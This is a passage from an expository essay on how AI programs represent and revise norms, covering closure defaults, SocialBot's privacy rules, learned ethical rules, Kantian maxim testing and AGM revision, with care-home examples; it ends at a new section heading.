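The plan contains no general statement about unmentioned cases. But `not` is negation as failure, so the guard succeeds whenever the program finds no prohibition, and the paramedic gets an answer. If the guard were `permits(manager, tell(P, medication(R)))`, the paramedic would get none. Whoever wrote the guard chose a closure rule, perhaps without noticing. Olson and colleagues find that an earlier system by Kollingbaum and Norman (2004), which also uses norms to guide plans, has only an implicit permissive default. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* makes this step more explicit by defining a weak permission as a failure to derive the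 opposite obligation, so a reader of the proof can see that no permissive norm supports the result.

A closure rule applies to every failed query, including those that fail because of a copying error or a missing fact. If the programmer forgot to enter a prohibition, the permissive rule allows what should have been forbidden, and an assistant might reveal something that a manager wanted to keep private. If the programmer forgot to enter a permission, the forbidding rule blocks what should have been allowed, and a paramedic might treat a patient without knowing that she takes a blood thinner. Which default is safer depends on whether a wrong disclosure or a wrong refusal would do more harm.

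The program could instead ask somebody. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes such a design, based on the theorem-proving system Athena. Its agents follow an ethical code that people have given them, and if their automated reasoning fails, they stop and ask a human for guidance. The care-home assistant could page the nurse with the paramedic's question. Until she replies, the paramedic learns no more than he would under the forbidding rule. But the assistant has not concluded that the manager forbids telling him, so it will not repeat that false conclusion to an inspector later. This is probably the best option for a care home, where somebody is always on duty, although it causes delay in an emergency.

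### Does a closure rule describe the code?

*Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca, 2020) sets out Alchourrón and Bulygin's argument in *Normative Systems* that "Everything that is not forbidden is permitted" is not true by definition, though it sounds as if it is. If it were, the permissive line would be harmless logic that held for every code, and the assistant could truthfully report that the manager permits telling the paramedic.

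The sentence can express a norm, by which an authority permits whatever it has not forbidden. An authority may issue such a norm or not, so the norm isn't a truth of logic. The sentence can also be a statement about a code, and then its truth depends on what "permitted" means. In the notation used earlier, with `↔` for "if and only if", the two main readings are:

```
¬N_x O¬A ↔ M_x P A     A is not forbidden by x if and only if A is weakly permitted by x
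¬N_x O¬A ↔ N_x P A     A is not forbidden by x if and only if A is strongly permitted by x
```

The first line is true of every code, because a weak permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but it adds nothing to the first failed query about the paramedic. The second line would settle his case, but it is false of the manager's code, which contains neither a prohibition on telling him nor a permission to tell him. It would be true if the manager had issued a closure norm. Barca adds two readings in which "not forbidden" means that the code expressly rules out the prohibition. One is also true by definition, while the truth of the other also depends on what the code contains.

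The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the opposite view. He accepted that law can be vague or contain conflicting reasons, but held that it has no gaps where it is silent, because closure rules, which he called "analytic truths", apply there. In one of his examples, one party to a dispute claims a service from the other, but no law gives the claimant a right to it. Raz concludes that the claimant has no such right and that the court should find for the other party.

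Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that Raz's rule can't decide a case. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the rule becomes "an act is not forbidden if and only if it is not forbidden". A judge's duty to dismiss the claim must then come from another source. Criminal law often has one, the rule that there is no crime without a law. Civil law is different, and Navarro quotes the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who saw no reason to assume that judges must refuse compensation for every wrong that no law specifically forbade in advance. Some authorities do close their codes on purpose, and Navarro gives the example of Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which expressly permits whatever the law doesn't prohibit. Bulygin (2002) accuses Raz of begging the question and argues that whether a legal system is complete is an empirical matter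 that logic alone cannot settle.

Some later theorists thought that Alchourrón and Bulygin had exaggerated the importance of the distinction between the two kinds of permission. Manuel Atienza and Juan Ruiz Manero asked how a norm that permits something differs from no norm at all. As Barca explains their view, a person is free to act in both situations, and a judge has to dismiss any complaint. Bulygin called this position the "new heresy". It is plausible for courts, but Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón derive the judge's duty from a norm that legal systems in our culture happen to contain. Nobody has adopted a corresponding norm for the care home, so even on their view the assistant can't infer what to do from the manager's silence.

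The permissive line is therefore a report only if the manager has said something like "anything I haven't banned is fine". If the programmer added it on his own initiative, it attributes a permission to her that she never gave. He could record his own decision more accurately:

```
permits(programmer, A) :- act(A), not forbids(manager, A), not permits(manager, A).
```

An inspector who asks about paramedics can then learn that the manager has no rule for them and that the programmer chose to allow an answer. The inspector may well object that this wasn't the programmer's decision, but the original line would have hidden the problem.

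The forbidding rule can also introduce a contradiction into a code. Guarinoni, in *Algunas reglas de clausura*, quotes Alchourrón and Bulygin's requirement that a closure rule settle every act in every case without making a consistent code inconsistent. A code can consistently permit both an act and its omission, but it can't consistently forbid both. If the code permits neither telling the paramedic nor staying silent, the forbidding rule prohibits both, and the assistant breaks the code whatever it does. For this reason, von Wright rejected the rule as absurd unless, for every possible act, the code already permits either the act or its omission.

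Guarinoni describes a caliph who forbids, on pain of death, everything he hasn't expressly permitted. His officials start executing people for things they have failed to do. The caliph issues more and more permissions, but he cannot think of every omission, and he repeals the law when he sees that he is about to depopulate the country. Guarinoni points out that such a law would make people punishable for failing to speak Sanskrit or to fly without a machine.

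The forbidding line in the assistant's program doesn't have this effect, because it covers only what the programmer has listed under `act`, and staying silent isn't on the list. SocialBot avoids the problem in a similar way, since its descriptions of behaviour contain only positive statements and it never has to determine whether it may refrain from sharing something. Both programs forbid unmentioned acts and allow omissions. This keeps the rule consistent, but it also makes doing nothing acceptable unless some other rule requires the program to act. Staying silent could do a lot of harm when a paramedic asks about Maria, though it does little when a stranger asks about Omar.

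### SocialBot and people who have said nothing

SocialBot's designers wrote out both closure rules. The program stores people's statements of norms, which Olson and colleagues call normative testimony. Suppose Maria used it and said, "You may tell my daughter what medicines I take." In a simplified version of SocialBot's format, the entry would be:

```
(isa n1 Norm)
(context n1 (daughterOf Maria ?d))
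(behavior n1 (and (isa ?act RevealingMedication)
                  (patient ?act Maria)
                  (recipient ?act ?d)))
(evaluation n1 Optional)
```

The context is the condition under which the norm applies, and the behaviour is what the norm covers. The evaluation is either obligatory, optional or impermissible. Like Karli's rules, the entry goes into its owner's partition of the knowledge base.

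The program infers Maria's beliefs about what is permissible from her statements each time it evaluates an act, rather than storing them. Under the forbidding default, it looks for a permission she has stated whose context holds and whose behaviour covers the proposed act, then checks that no prohibition overrides it. An obligation counts as a permission here. If Maria says that SocialBot must tell her daughter, the program allows a plan to do so that arises for another reason, but it doesn't form one because of the obligation.

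If the search finds nothing, a closure rule supplies the belief:

```
(<== (impermissible ?b ?c) (uninferredSentence (permissible ?b ?c)))     ; forbidding
(<== (permissible ?b ?c) (uninferredSentence (impermissible ?b ?c)))     ; permissive
```

Here `?b` is the behaviour, `?c` is the context, `<==` means "if", and `uninferredSentence` is negation as failure. A designer picks one of the two rules for each kind of act. Olson and colleagues recommend the forbidding rule for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information and the permissive rule for simple ones such as walking or sitting. SocialBot answers questions about its users, so it follows the forbidding rule.

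Both rules yield conclusions about what a person believes, not just about what the agent should do. Suppose Omar has told SocialBot that he likes tea and has said nothing about who may know. From his silence, the forbidding rule implies that he considers it impermissible to tell anyone, even the cook, while the permissive rule would imply that he considers it permissible to tell everyone. Omar may never have thought about the question, and the view each rule attributes to him comes from the designer's choice of default.

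Olson and colleagues openly call the defaults assumptions. But once the program has drawn the conclusion, a belief based on Omar's words looks the same as one based on his silence. The program could protect his privacy without attributing a view to him. It could refuse to share simply because it has found no permission.

The distinction also disappears from SocialBot's replies. If a user called Jan asks what Karli likes and there is no preference on record, SocialBot answers, "I don't know." If it has a preference on record but can't infer that Karli permits sharing it, it answers, "Sorry I can't say." Jan gets this second reply if Karli has forbidden it to tell her, and also if Karli has never mentioned the matter. The vagueness has some value in ordinary conversation, because "Karli told me not to tell you" could itself be embarrassing. (Jan can still work out that Karli has some preference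 on record, or the answer would have been "I don't know".)

A paramedic needs to know whether Maria has refused to let anyone see her medication list or the assistant simply has no instructions, because he would have to consider a refusal but could otherwise ask the nurse. SocialBot's reply leaves out this distinction, but its knowledge base preserves it, since it contains a statement from Karli in only one of these cases. A programmer could therefore make the reply more informative by having the program query Karli's statements as well as her inferred beliefs.

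### Learning rules from judged cases

A closure rule treats all unmentioned cases alike, whether the person asking is a paramedic or a journalist. Some designers have instead tried to make the program work out a more specific rule. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a customer-service chatbot that would do this. A company's code of conduct calls for things like honesty and confidentiality, but it rarely specifies which replies to a customer would be dishonest, and experts can't write detailed rules for every situation.

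The chatbot starts with a few rules, such as "giving a customer incorrect information is unethical." A trainer then types in customers' questions and possible replies, and labels each reply as unethical or not. A learning program uses a technique called inductive logic programming to search for if-then rules that fit these labels and the existing knowledge. The chatbot adds the rules it finds to its knowledge base and applies them to later cases.

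In the worked example, the trainer first rejects a reply that claims, without evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. From this one case the program learns `unethical(V) :- answer(V)`, which makes every answer unethical. The trainer then accepts a reply with supporting evidence, and the program narrows the rule to answers without it. Later the trainer rejects "Without our product you become fat", which exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts a reply that only exploits emotions. The program then learns a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

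Nobody at the company had issued either of these rules, and nobody thought that all answers were unethical. The trainer only judged particular replies, so a learned rule is best read as a hypothesis about what those judgments have in common. If the rule doesn't fit the next judgment, the program changes it, just as Anscombe's detective changes his list when it doesn't match the basket. If the trainer's job is to apply the company's code, his labels might be reports too, and he can be wrong about the code and pass the error on to the program.

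Several rules can fit the same judgments. Suppose the care-home manager approves of telling the paramedic what medication Maria takes and disapproves of telling a journalist. A program could learn that it may tell anyone who is treating the resident, or that it may tell anyone in uniform. More cases would help rule out the second hypothesis, but the choice also depends on the programmer, who lists in advance which conditions a learned rule may contain. The chatbot's list contains only lack of evidence, spreading false beliefs and exploiting emotions, so a trainer who rejected a reply for being rude couldn't teach the program a rule against rudeness.

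A learned rule can become somebody's norm if that person has the authority to adopt it and does so. Dyoub and colleagues think explicit rules for machines should come from "competent judges or ethicists", or from a consensus among ethicists, and they present their method as a way to help develop such rules. If the manager reads "telling anyone who is treating the resident is permitted" and approves it, the rule becomes hers. Without such approval, the learned rule still sits in the knowledge base next to the company's own rules, and the predicate `unethical` cannot record where a rule came from. There is little evidence so far about how well the method works, because Dyoub and colleagues tried it only on a small set of examples they had made up and left real conversations for future work.

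Earlier learning systems raise the same question about rankings. Dyoub and colleagues describe EthEl, a 2008 program that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. It weights several duties and learns when one action takes precedence over another. If it learns that a patient's health outweighs her wish to be left alone, somebody still has to say whether that priority is the patient's, her doctor's, or only a pattern in the training cases.

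### Testing a reason for acting

Taylor Olson, who also led the work on SocialBot, argues in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) that moral rules can't come from examples alone, because a purely bottom-up method infers what ought to be done from what is the case. SocialBot isn't purely bottom-up, since it starts with some rules and its examples carry moral labels. But Olson also doubts that people can list all their moral intuitions in advance, and proposes giving the program a single principle from which it can derive verdicts about new cases.

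The principle is Immanuel Kant's formula of the universal law, which tells you to act only on a maxim that you could also will as a law for everyone. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Philosophers disagree about what could go wrong when a maxim becomes a universal law. Olson follows the interpretation of Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which the question is whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

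```
Perm(M)  if and only if  no contradiction follows from
                         Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M)
```

M is the maxim of an agent a, UL(M) is the same maxim turned into a law for everyone, and Γ (gamma) stands for background facts about the world. The rule is a test of whether a contradiction results when the agent wills M and UL(M) together.

In Olson's first example, Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it from Jan by falsely promising to pay it back. The proof needs three background facts:

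- Somebody else also wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets you money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The universal law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Another person wants travel money, so at least one false promise occurs. Lenders then stop believing promises to repay (the third fact), and Karli's promise won't get her any money (the second). But to act on her maxim, she must regard the promise as a way to get money. She would then will both that the promise gets her money and that it doesn't, so the maxim is impermissible. None of the background facts is about right and wrong.

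Because the test takes purposes into account, it can permit a physical action in one case and forbid it in another. Olson compares two people who cut someone. One is a woman who murders a rival with a knife to get a job, and the other is a surgeon who operates on a willing patient to save her life. If everyone murdered their rivals, somebody would murder this woman too, and she wouldn't keep the job. Surgery would still save lives if every surgeon performed it, so the test permits it. A stored rule against causing harm would need a separate exception for surgeons.

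The care-home assistant could test the maxim "I will tell the paramedic what Maria takes so that she gets the right treatment". If everyone with that purpose did the same, telling paramedics would still help patients. Given ordinary background facts, no contradiction follows, so the test permits the assistant to tell him even though nobody has written a rule about paramedics.

However, the test can also permit something because a fact is missing. Without the third fact in Karli's case, the program can't derive that her promise would fail, so it finds no contradiction and permits the false promise. Olson's forbidding default, which makes a maxim impermissible if the program can't prove it permissible, doesn't help with missing facts, because by Olson's rule a maxim counts as permissible whenever no contradiction follows. The default only supplies the last step of the proofs, from "not provably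 permissible" to "impermissible". There is also a practical problem, because Olson's logic includes first-order logic, and no program can determine in every case that a set of first-order statements will never yield a contradiction. A working assistant would have to stop searching at some point and treat its failure to find a contradiction as proof that there is none.

The verdict also depends on how somebody describes the action. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder, and that the test might permit a maxim containing it. The paper assumes that a suitable maxim is already available and accepts that choosing one may require moral judgment. For the paramedic, a programmer could write "tell a person in uniform" or "tell a person who is treating Maria". If everyone told people in uniform, impostors would have a reason to wear uniforms,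 so the first maxim might fail the test and the second might pass.

The manager has still issued no norm about paramedics, so the result would be false if stored as `permits(manager, tell(paramedic, medication(maria)))`. With the label `universal_law` in place of `manager`, the entry would state what follows from Kant's principle, as Olson formalises it, and the stored facts. That is a norm-proposition about a very small code, and an error in the facts could make it false. A Kantian might dislike the label, since Kant thought the principle binds every rational agent and isn't just one code among others. But the manager could accept every step of the derivation and still decide that, in her care home, only nurses may answer a paramedic's questions.

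## Correcting a record, tracking a change and making a new rule

On Friday, somebody deletes the care home's first rule from the assistant's rule base:

```
forbids(manager, tell(V, diagnosis(R))) :- visitor(V).
```

The deletion has three possible explanations. The first is that a clerk entering the hospital's visiting rules mistakenly typed `manager` instead of `hospital`, so the care home never had this rule. The second is that the manager did issue the rule but withdrew it on Friday morning, and the clerk then removed the entry. The third is that nobody had decided anything before the deletion. In this case, the manager has given the assistant's operator, who runs it from day to day, authority over what it may disclose, and the operator ends the prohibition by deleting the line.

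In every case the edit leaves the same rule base, from which the program can no longer derive a prohibition on telling visitors a diagnosis, but the justification for the edit differs. To fix the typing error, the clerk needs evidence that the manager never issued the rule, such as her original notice. After a repeal, he needs evidence that she withdrew it. The operator needs authority rather than evidence, because there was no earlier decision for his edit to match.

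Who makes the edit also matters. If a trainee with no authority deletes the mistyped line, or the line for a rule that the manager has already repealed, the record becomes accurate, even if he should have asked first. If the rule is still in force, his deletion doesn't repeal it and only makes the record false.

The histories also differ in whether the assistant's earlier conduct broke a rule. Suppose that on Tuesday the camera missed a visitor and the assistant told her Omar's diagnosis. If the entry was a typing error, the assistant broke no rule of the care home. If the manager or the operator ended the prohibition on Friday, the assistant broke a rule then in force, unless they backdated the decision.

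### Removing a rule that nobody wrote

The best-known formal theory of how to change a body of statements grew out of the study of repealed laws. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, were working on legal codes. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who had been studying counterfactuals, later joined them, and in 1985 they published a general theory of changing beliefs, now called AGM after their initials. It has three operations on a set of statements K, which contains everything that follows from it:

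```
expansion      K + a    add a, and whatever follows from a and K together
contraction    K − a    remove enough that a no longer follows
revision       K * a    add a, after removing whatever conflicts with it
```

In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) match these operations to what legislators do: expansion to issuing a rule, contraction to repealing one, and revision to amending the code. Almeida and Casals (2026) explain in *From Doyle to AGM* that revision can be defined using the other two. To revise by a, you contract by "not a" and then expand by a.

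AGM constrains these operations with postulates. A contraction must remove the given statement from K unless it is a logical truth, must not add anything, and must leave K unchanged if the statement wasn't in it. But as *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) points out, the postulates do not specify exactly which beliefs to remove.

That freedom matters when the unwanted prohibition is one that the program derived. Ben, the volunteer who reads to residents, is an example:

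```
forbids(manager, tell_diagnosis(P)) :- counts_as(manager, P, visitor).   % 1
counts_as(manager, P, visitor) :- volunteer(P).                          % 2
volunteer(ben).                                                          % 3
```

The manager announces that telling Ben a diagnosis is no longer forbidden. The programmer can't delete that prohibition directly, because it follows from the three lines together, so at least one of them has to change. Without line 1, the assistant could tell a diagnosis to anybody's family, or to a journalist. Without line 2, volunteers would no longer count as visitors for any purpose, so a rule that visitors must leave by eight would no longer cover them. Without line 3, the rule base would no longer include the fact that Ben is a volunteer, although he still is one.

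Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2008) would rule out deleting line 3. In *Changing Legal Systems*, they argue that the facts of a case are evidence for applying norms and should stay fixed when the norms change. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they use a rule that people with a high income pay the top rate of tax. Nino has a high income, so he pays it. They then define a contraction that satisfies all the AGM postulates but depends only on what the rules and facts imply, not on the rules themselves. If it withdraws the claim that Nino's income is high, the tax rule changes too, and the top rate applies whatever a person's income.

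That leaves lines 1 and 2. In AGM, the choice depends on a selection function, which somebody has to supply to pick out the preferred ways of giving up rules. If dropping line 1 and dropping line 2 are equally preferred, the contraction keeps only what the two options have in common, so both rules go. Maranhão and colleagues describe the same problem in a code which states that Brasília is Brazil's capital and that the federal administration must be in the capital. When a new rule places the administration in Rio de Janeiro, the legislature could be taken to have dropped either of the old rules, or both. Maranhão and colleagues want a formal model to show all these possibilities and leave the choice to legal argument. Another option is what Maranhão calls refinement, which weakens a rule by adding an exception. Refining line 1 would make it cover every visitor except Ben.

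After the manager's announcement, an accurate report would be that she has lifted the prohibition for Ben but hasn't settled which of her rules has changed. A program that picks one makes part of her decision for her. If she says instead that she never forbade telling Ben, as in the typing-error version of the case, then one of the lines is wrong about her code or the facts, and the programmer can find out which by checking her notices and the list of volunteers.

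Keeping issued rules apart from derived ones in a record also matters when rules are repealed. Maranhão and colleagues compare two criminal codes that protect people under 14. One states that age in an explicit rule. In the other, the protection follows from a general rule about people who are not legally competent and a definition that sets competence at 14. Both codes forbid the same acts. If the legislature raises the age of competence to 16, the derived protection rises with it, but the explicit rule still gives the age as 14, and lawyers have to decide whether the new definition affects it. Someone who had recorded only which acts each code forbids could not have predicted this difference.

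The AGM postulate called recovery fits rule bases especially badly. It requires that if you remove a statement and then put it back, you regain everything you had before. Suppose the programmer deletes line 2 to lift the prohibition on telling Ben, and a week later the manager reinstates that prohibition. Adding a line about Ben doesn't make volunteers count as visitors again. A logically closed set would recover line 2, but only because it had kept the statement "if telling Ben is forbidden, then volunteers count as visitors", which follows from line 2 but which no manager would issue.

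Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, tested how much of the theory still holds when rules replace statements. In input/output logic, results about finite bases of beliefs mostly carried over to bases of rules, which helps a programmer who stores the manager's rules as a finite list. Results about closed sets were much harder to transfer. The recovery postulate could be satisfied in "basic output", a version of the logic that allows reasoning by cases, but not in the weaker "simple-minded output".

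### A record that was wrong and a record that is out of date

AGM treats the typing error and the repeal alike, since both call for a contraction. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that no single set of postulates could suit both kinds of change. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they reserved "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and used "update" for changing a knowledge base to match a change in the world. Recording Joe's 5% raise in a salary database is an update, while correcting his old salary after discovering that the clerk entered it wrongly is a revision.

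Correcting a record and tracking a change can require different conclusions from the same sentence. Suppose a notice in the care home is torn, and the programmer can tell only that the manager has banned either photography or filming, but not both. He then learns that photography is banned. If he learned this from an intact copy of the notice, he can conclude that filming isn't banned. If he learned it because the manager banned photography this morning, he can't, since the torn notice might have been about filming, in which case both are now banned. Under AGM, he would draw the first conclusion either way, because AGM simply adds any new statement that is consistent with the old ones. Katsuno and Mendelzon therefore found that the AGM postulates needed drastic changes to describe updates.

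Correcting the clerk's error is therefore a revision, and recording the manager's repeal is an update. The operator's deletion is neither, because he is changing the rules rather than learning about them. Anyone else who keeps a copy of the rules, such as the hospital next door, then has to update it.

### What happens to Tuesday's breach

The assistant can look for breaches with a version of the earlier rule, `breach(X, A) :- forbids(X, A), done(A).` On Thursday, this rule and the log imply that Tuesday's disclosure broke the manager's code. After Friday's deletion, they no longer do. That is correct if the entry was a typing error. If the manager repealed the prohibition on Friday, it is wrong, because the disclosure took place while the prohibition was in force.

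Lawyers have names for the two effects, though usage varies between legal systems. As Governatori and Rotolo use the terms, annulment removes a norm and all its effects, including past ones, while abrogation removes the norm but lets some or all of its past effects stand. They found that deleting a rule from a program models annulment well enough. Abrogation was harder to model, because deleting the rule also removes the conclusions that depended on it.

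Their example shows how selective an abrogation can be. In 2006, one norm classes anybody with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007, the legislature retroactively removes the first norm, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. If the removal is an annulment, somebody who earns 4,000 euros loses her claim to the house. If it is an abrogation, jurists may argue that she keeps the house, which depended on her old status as a needy person, but can't use that status to claim the new medical aid.

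In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo handle this by giving every norm two dates. The first places the norm in a version of the legal system, and the second determines when the norm is in force according to that version. A query therefore also needs two dates. In their tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for incomes above $100,000, and the legislature lowers the rate to 30% on 15 February. For the same income, an employee owes 50% if she files her return on 20 January and 30% if she files it after 15 February.

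Applied to Tuesday's disclosure, the two dates give these answers:

| What happens on Friday | Tuesday's version, about Tuesday | Friday's version, about Tuesday | Friday's version, about Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager abrogates the rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| The manager annuls the rule | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| The clerk corrects his typing error | Forbidden, but this is false | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

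The annulment and the correction produce the same pattern, so even two dates don't distinguish them. Tuesday's answer was true before the annulment, but in the typing-error case it was never true. Governatori and Rotolo's versions are versions of the law, and a clerk's mistake doesn't create a new version of the law. To distinguish the two cases, a programmer would need a separate log of changes to the file, with a reason for each.

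Their annulment must also deal with the conclusions drawn from the annulled rule. Suppose the manager restricted the assistant's access to medical files because of Tuesday's breach. Annulling the rule should cancel the restriction too, unless it had an independent ground, such as a security fault. Governatori and Rotolo's procedure adds rules that block every conclusion depending on the annulled norm, unless another norm supports it. In an abrogation, by contrast, the rule stays in the system in a form that can no longer produce effects. They concluded at first that AGM-style methods handle such changes badly, especially retroactive ones. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, Rotolo (2010) softened this view and found that, under some restrictions, revising the base of rules can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation.

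The rule base can also include the operator's authority. Governatori and Rotolo use meta-rules, whose conclusions are rules, to state the conditions under which someone can create or change a norm. Under one such meta-rule, a disclosure rule could have no effect once the operator deletes it. The program could then treat the trainee's deletion as damage to the record and the operator's as a change in the code, as long as it can identify who made each deletion.

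### Statements that override one another

When Karli changes her mind, SocialBot adds her new statement to the old ones with a time stamp. It never deletes anything, and works out which statements still apply whenever it needs to. Olson and colleagues contrast this with systems that rewrite conflicting norms and so have to keep track of the edits.

Under SocialBot's forbidding default, a prohibition that applies to the situation and covers the proposed act defeats a permission in two cases:

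- Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers only part of what the permission covers. The order doesn't matter here.

A permission therefore survives only if any such prohibition is at least as broad and came earlier. An obligation counts as a permission for this purpose. Following Alf Ross's classification, Olson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two norms cover the same behaviour. In an indirect conflict, the behaviour covered by one norm falls within that covered by the other. In an intersecting conflict, the two only partly overlap.

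| Conflict | What Karli says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Do not share my prescriptions", and later "You may share my prescriptions" | Sharing them is permissible, because the permission came later |
| Indirect, narrower permission | "Do not share my medical records", and later "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | Her husband is an exception; in the reverse order, the prohibition would win |
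| Indirect, narrower prohibition | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | Her husband is an exception, in either order |
| Intersecting | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" | Sharing is permissible unless it upsets him, in either order |

Lawyers use similar criteria, but theirs can conflict. A later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets the operators of federal roads use the roadside commercially, and an older rule that lets electricity companies run power lines there. The statute is later, but the older rule seems more specific because it concerns one kind of company. However, the statute could also count as more specific, since it concerns roads that private companies operate. SocialBot avoids such deadlocks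 by favouring prohibitions, and Olson and colleagues prove that it never concludes that Karli considers the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context.

This makes SocialBot discreet, but it may misinterpret what people want. If Karli says, "You must share my health conditions with my children", and later, "Do not share my medical records", the program concludes that she no longer wants her children to know. A lawyer who preferred specific rules to general ones would conclude that she still does, and so might her children. Lifting a prohibition also takes careful wording. If Karli has forbidden SocialBot to tell her husband about her prescriptions, saying "You may share my medical records" won't change that. She has to mention him, or at least give a permission no broader than the original prohibition.

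Olson and colleagues tested the program on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered every combination of conflicts, preferences and questions in their design. In each dialogue, a user stated two preferences and two norms, and a second user then asked what the first one liked or disliked. In dialogue 766, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He adds, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates", and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the correct reply is "I can't say." Both norms apply to SocialBot telling Socrates about juice, and the prohibition wins even though the permission came later.

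SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 dialogues. Olson and colleagues point out that this is very unlikely to be chance, since each question had five possible replies. But they also wrote the correct replies, so the test mainly shows that the program interprets these sentences and applies the overriding rules as intended. They are still collecting the conversations with real users needed to test whether the rules match what people mean. The test covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences. SocialBot also handles only one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's.

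Keeping every statement works well when Karli repeals a prohibition, because the program still has the earlier prohibition and its date. A programmer could work out what she permitted last Tuesday by ignoring everything she has said since. It works less well when SocialBot misreads a sentence and stores a prohibition that Karli never stated. Her later permission can override the prohibition, but the false entry stays in her partition as something she once said.

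In the 1990s, Alchourrón objected more broadly to logics in which one rule defeats another. According to Maranhão and colleagues, he thought these logics hid the fact that somebody had revised a premise, and he wanted such revisions to be visible. Karli's old prohibition looks the same in the knowledge base whether or not it still has any effect, so a reader has to compare it with her other statements to find out.

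### An accurate record of a bad rule

Suppose the manager forbids telling residents their own diagnoses because those conversations take up too much of the nurses' time, and the programmer records the rule correctly. One of the nurses thinks it is a terrible rule, but nothing in the rule base supports her view. On the descriptive reading, an entry is faulty only if it doesn't match the manager's code, and this one matches. The formal tools don't help her either, because they apply only after somebody has issued a new norm, withdrawn an old one or found a mistake. AGM can guide the removal of the manager's rule, but it doesn't provide a reason to remove it.

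One reply is that the rule base can also store the standards by which people judge rules. Courts similarly test ordinary rules against a constitution. Maranhão and colleagues discuss whether a search order lets the police read the messages on a phone. If stored messages are property, the ordinary rule about searches allows reading them, but doing so may violate the constitutional freedom of communication. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Riley v. California* (2014) by making an exception for the digital contents of phones. Maranhão has also proposed a formal model of legal interpretation that represents such values as rules.

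The care home could do the same. If the manager's code also contains the principle that residents have a right to know about their own health, the program can derive that her new rule conflicts with it. The nurse can then tell the manager that the rule is wrong by the home's own standards. In practice, this criticism may be enough.

However, the program has derived another report, that two of the manager's norms conflict. The manager could restore consistency by dropping the principle instead of the rule, and Maranhão's model also allows values to be revised. A further entry stating that the principle outranks the rule would again be a fact about how her code ranks things. The principle could also be bad. If the highest value in the code is that nothing should take up the nurses' time, the new rule fits it perfectly. Criticising that value would require a still higher standard, which would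 be open to the same question.

A programmer can stop this regress by making some rules impossible to change. Governatori and Rotolo's system, for example, has a class of unmodifiable rules, whose content is the same in every version of the code. But an unmodifiable rule can still be bad, and the manager could make her value about the nurses' time one of these rules.

People also run out of reasons, so the regress isn't peculiar to rule bases. But the nurse can stop at a standard she accepts herself, whereas the last entry in a purely descriptive rule base is a standard that somebody else accepts. Storing values therefore helps a system criticise a code whose rules conflict with its own principles, but not a code whose rules and principles are both callous.

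The criticism of Dargasz's bridge robot comes from outside its store of rules. The robot starts with no moral rules. If it carries on with its delivery while somebody is drowning, the moral judge sends back the obligation it neglected and the reason for that obligation. The robot adds a rule linking the two and ranks it above the rules it had been acting on. The judge only has to disapprove of what the robot did, not show that it misreported anybody's code.

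This procedure adds rules and rankings but never removes them. If the judge first teaches the robot to rank rescue above not pushing people off the bridge, and later teaches it the reverse, each rule ends up ranked above the other. Removing the earlier ranking would require a contraction.

Dargasz describes the judge as a moral authority, such as a group of people with a stake in the system. In the experiments, though, the judge was a module that applied its own rules, so whoever wrote those rules set the standard for criticising the robot.

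## From believing that a norm exists to acting on it

A program can keep a perfect record of the manager's rules and never act on any of them. In the 1990s, the Italian cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi began to study what has to happen in between. Conte and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Mental Path of Norms*, treat an agent's beliefs about norms, its acceptance of norms and the interplay between norms and goals as separate subjects. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, sets out the path as a series of steps. For the care home's rule about falls, they would go roughly like this:

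1. The assistant recognises the rule as a norm, and not just as advice or a request, and acknowledges the manager's authority.
2. It believes that the norm applies to it, and that Maria's fall is a case the norm covers.
3. It forms the goal of alerting a nurse.
4. It considers its reasons for complying or not, and decides. If it decides to comply, the goal becomes an intention.
5. It sends the alert, which may fail by accident.

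The first two steps produce only beliefs. Some are about Maria, and the others are norm-propositions, such as that the manager's code obliges the assistant to alert a nurse. Any of them can be false. The third step, norm adoption, produces a goal, which the assistant can achieve or abandon but which is neither true nor false.

An agent can stop at several points between believing that a norm exists and acting on it. According to Castelfranchi, an agent may drop a goal that came from a norm because it conflicts with another goal or with another norm the agent has accepted, or because it is physically impossible, as when the pager is broken. An agent may also believe that the norm addresses a group the agent doesn't belong to. None of this affects the norm itself. Castelfranchi says that people can refuse to do what a norm requires, but they can't cancel the duty.

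### Taking over somebody else's goal

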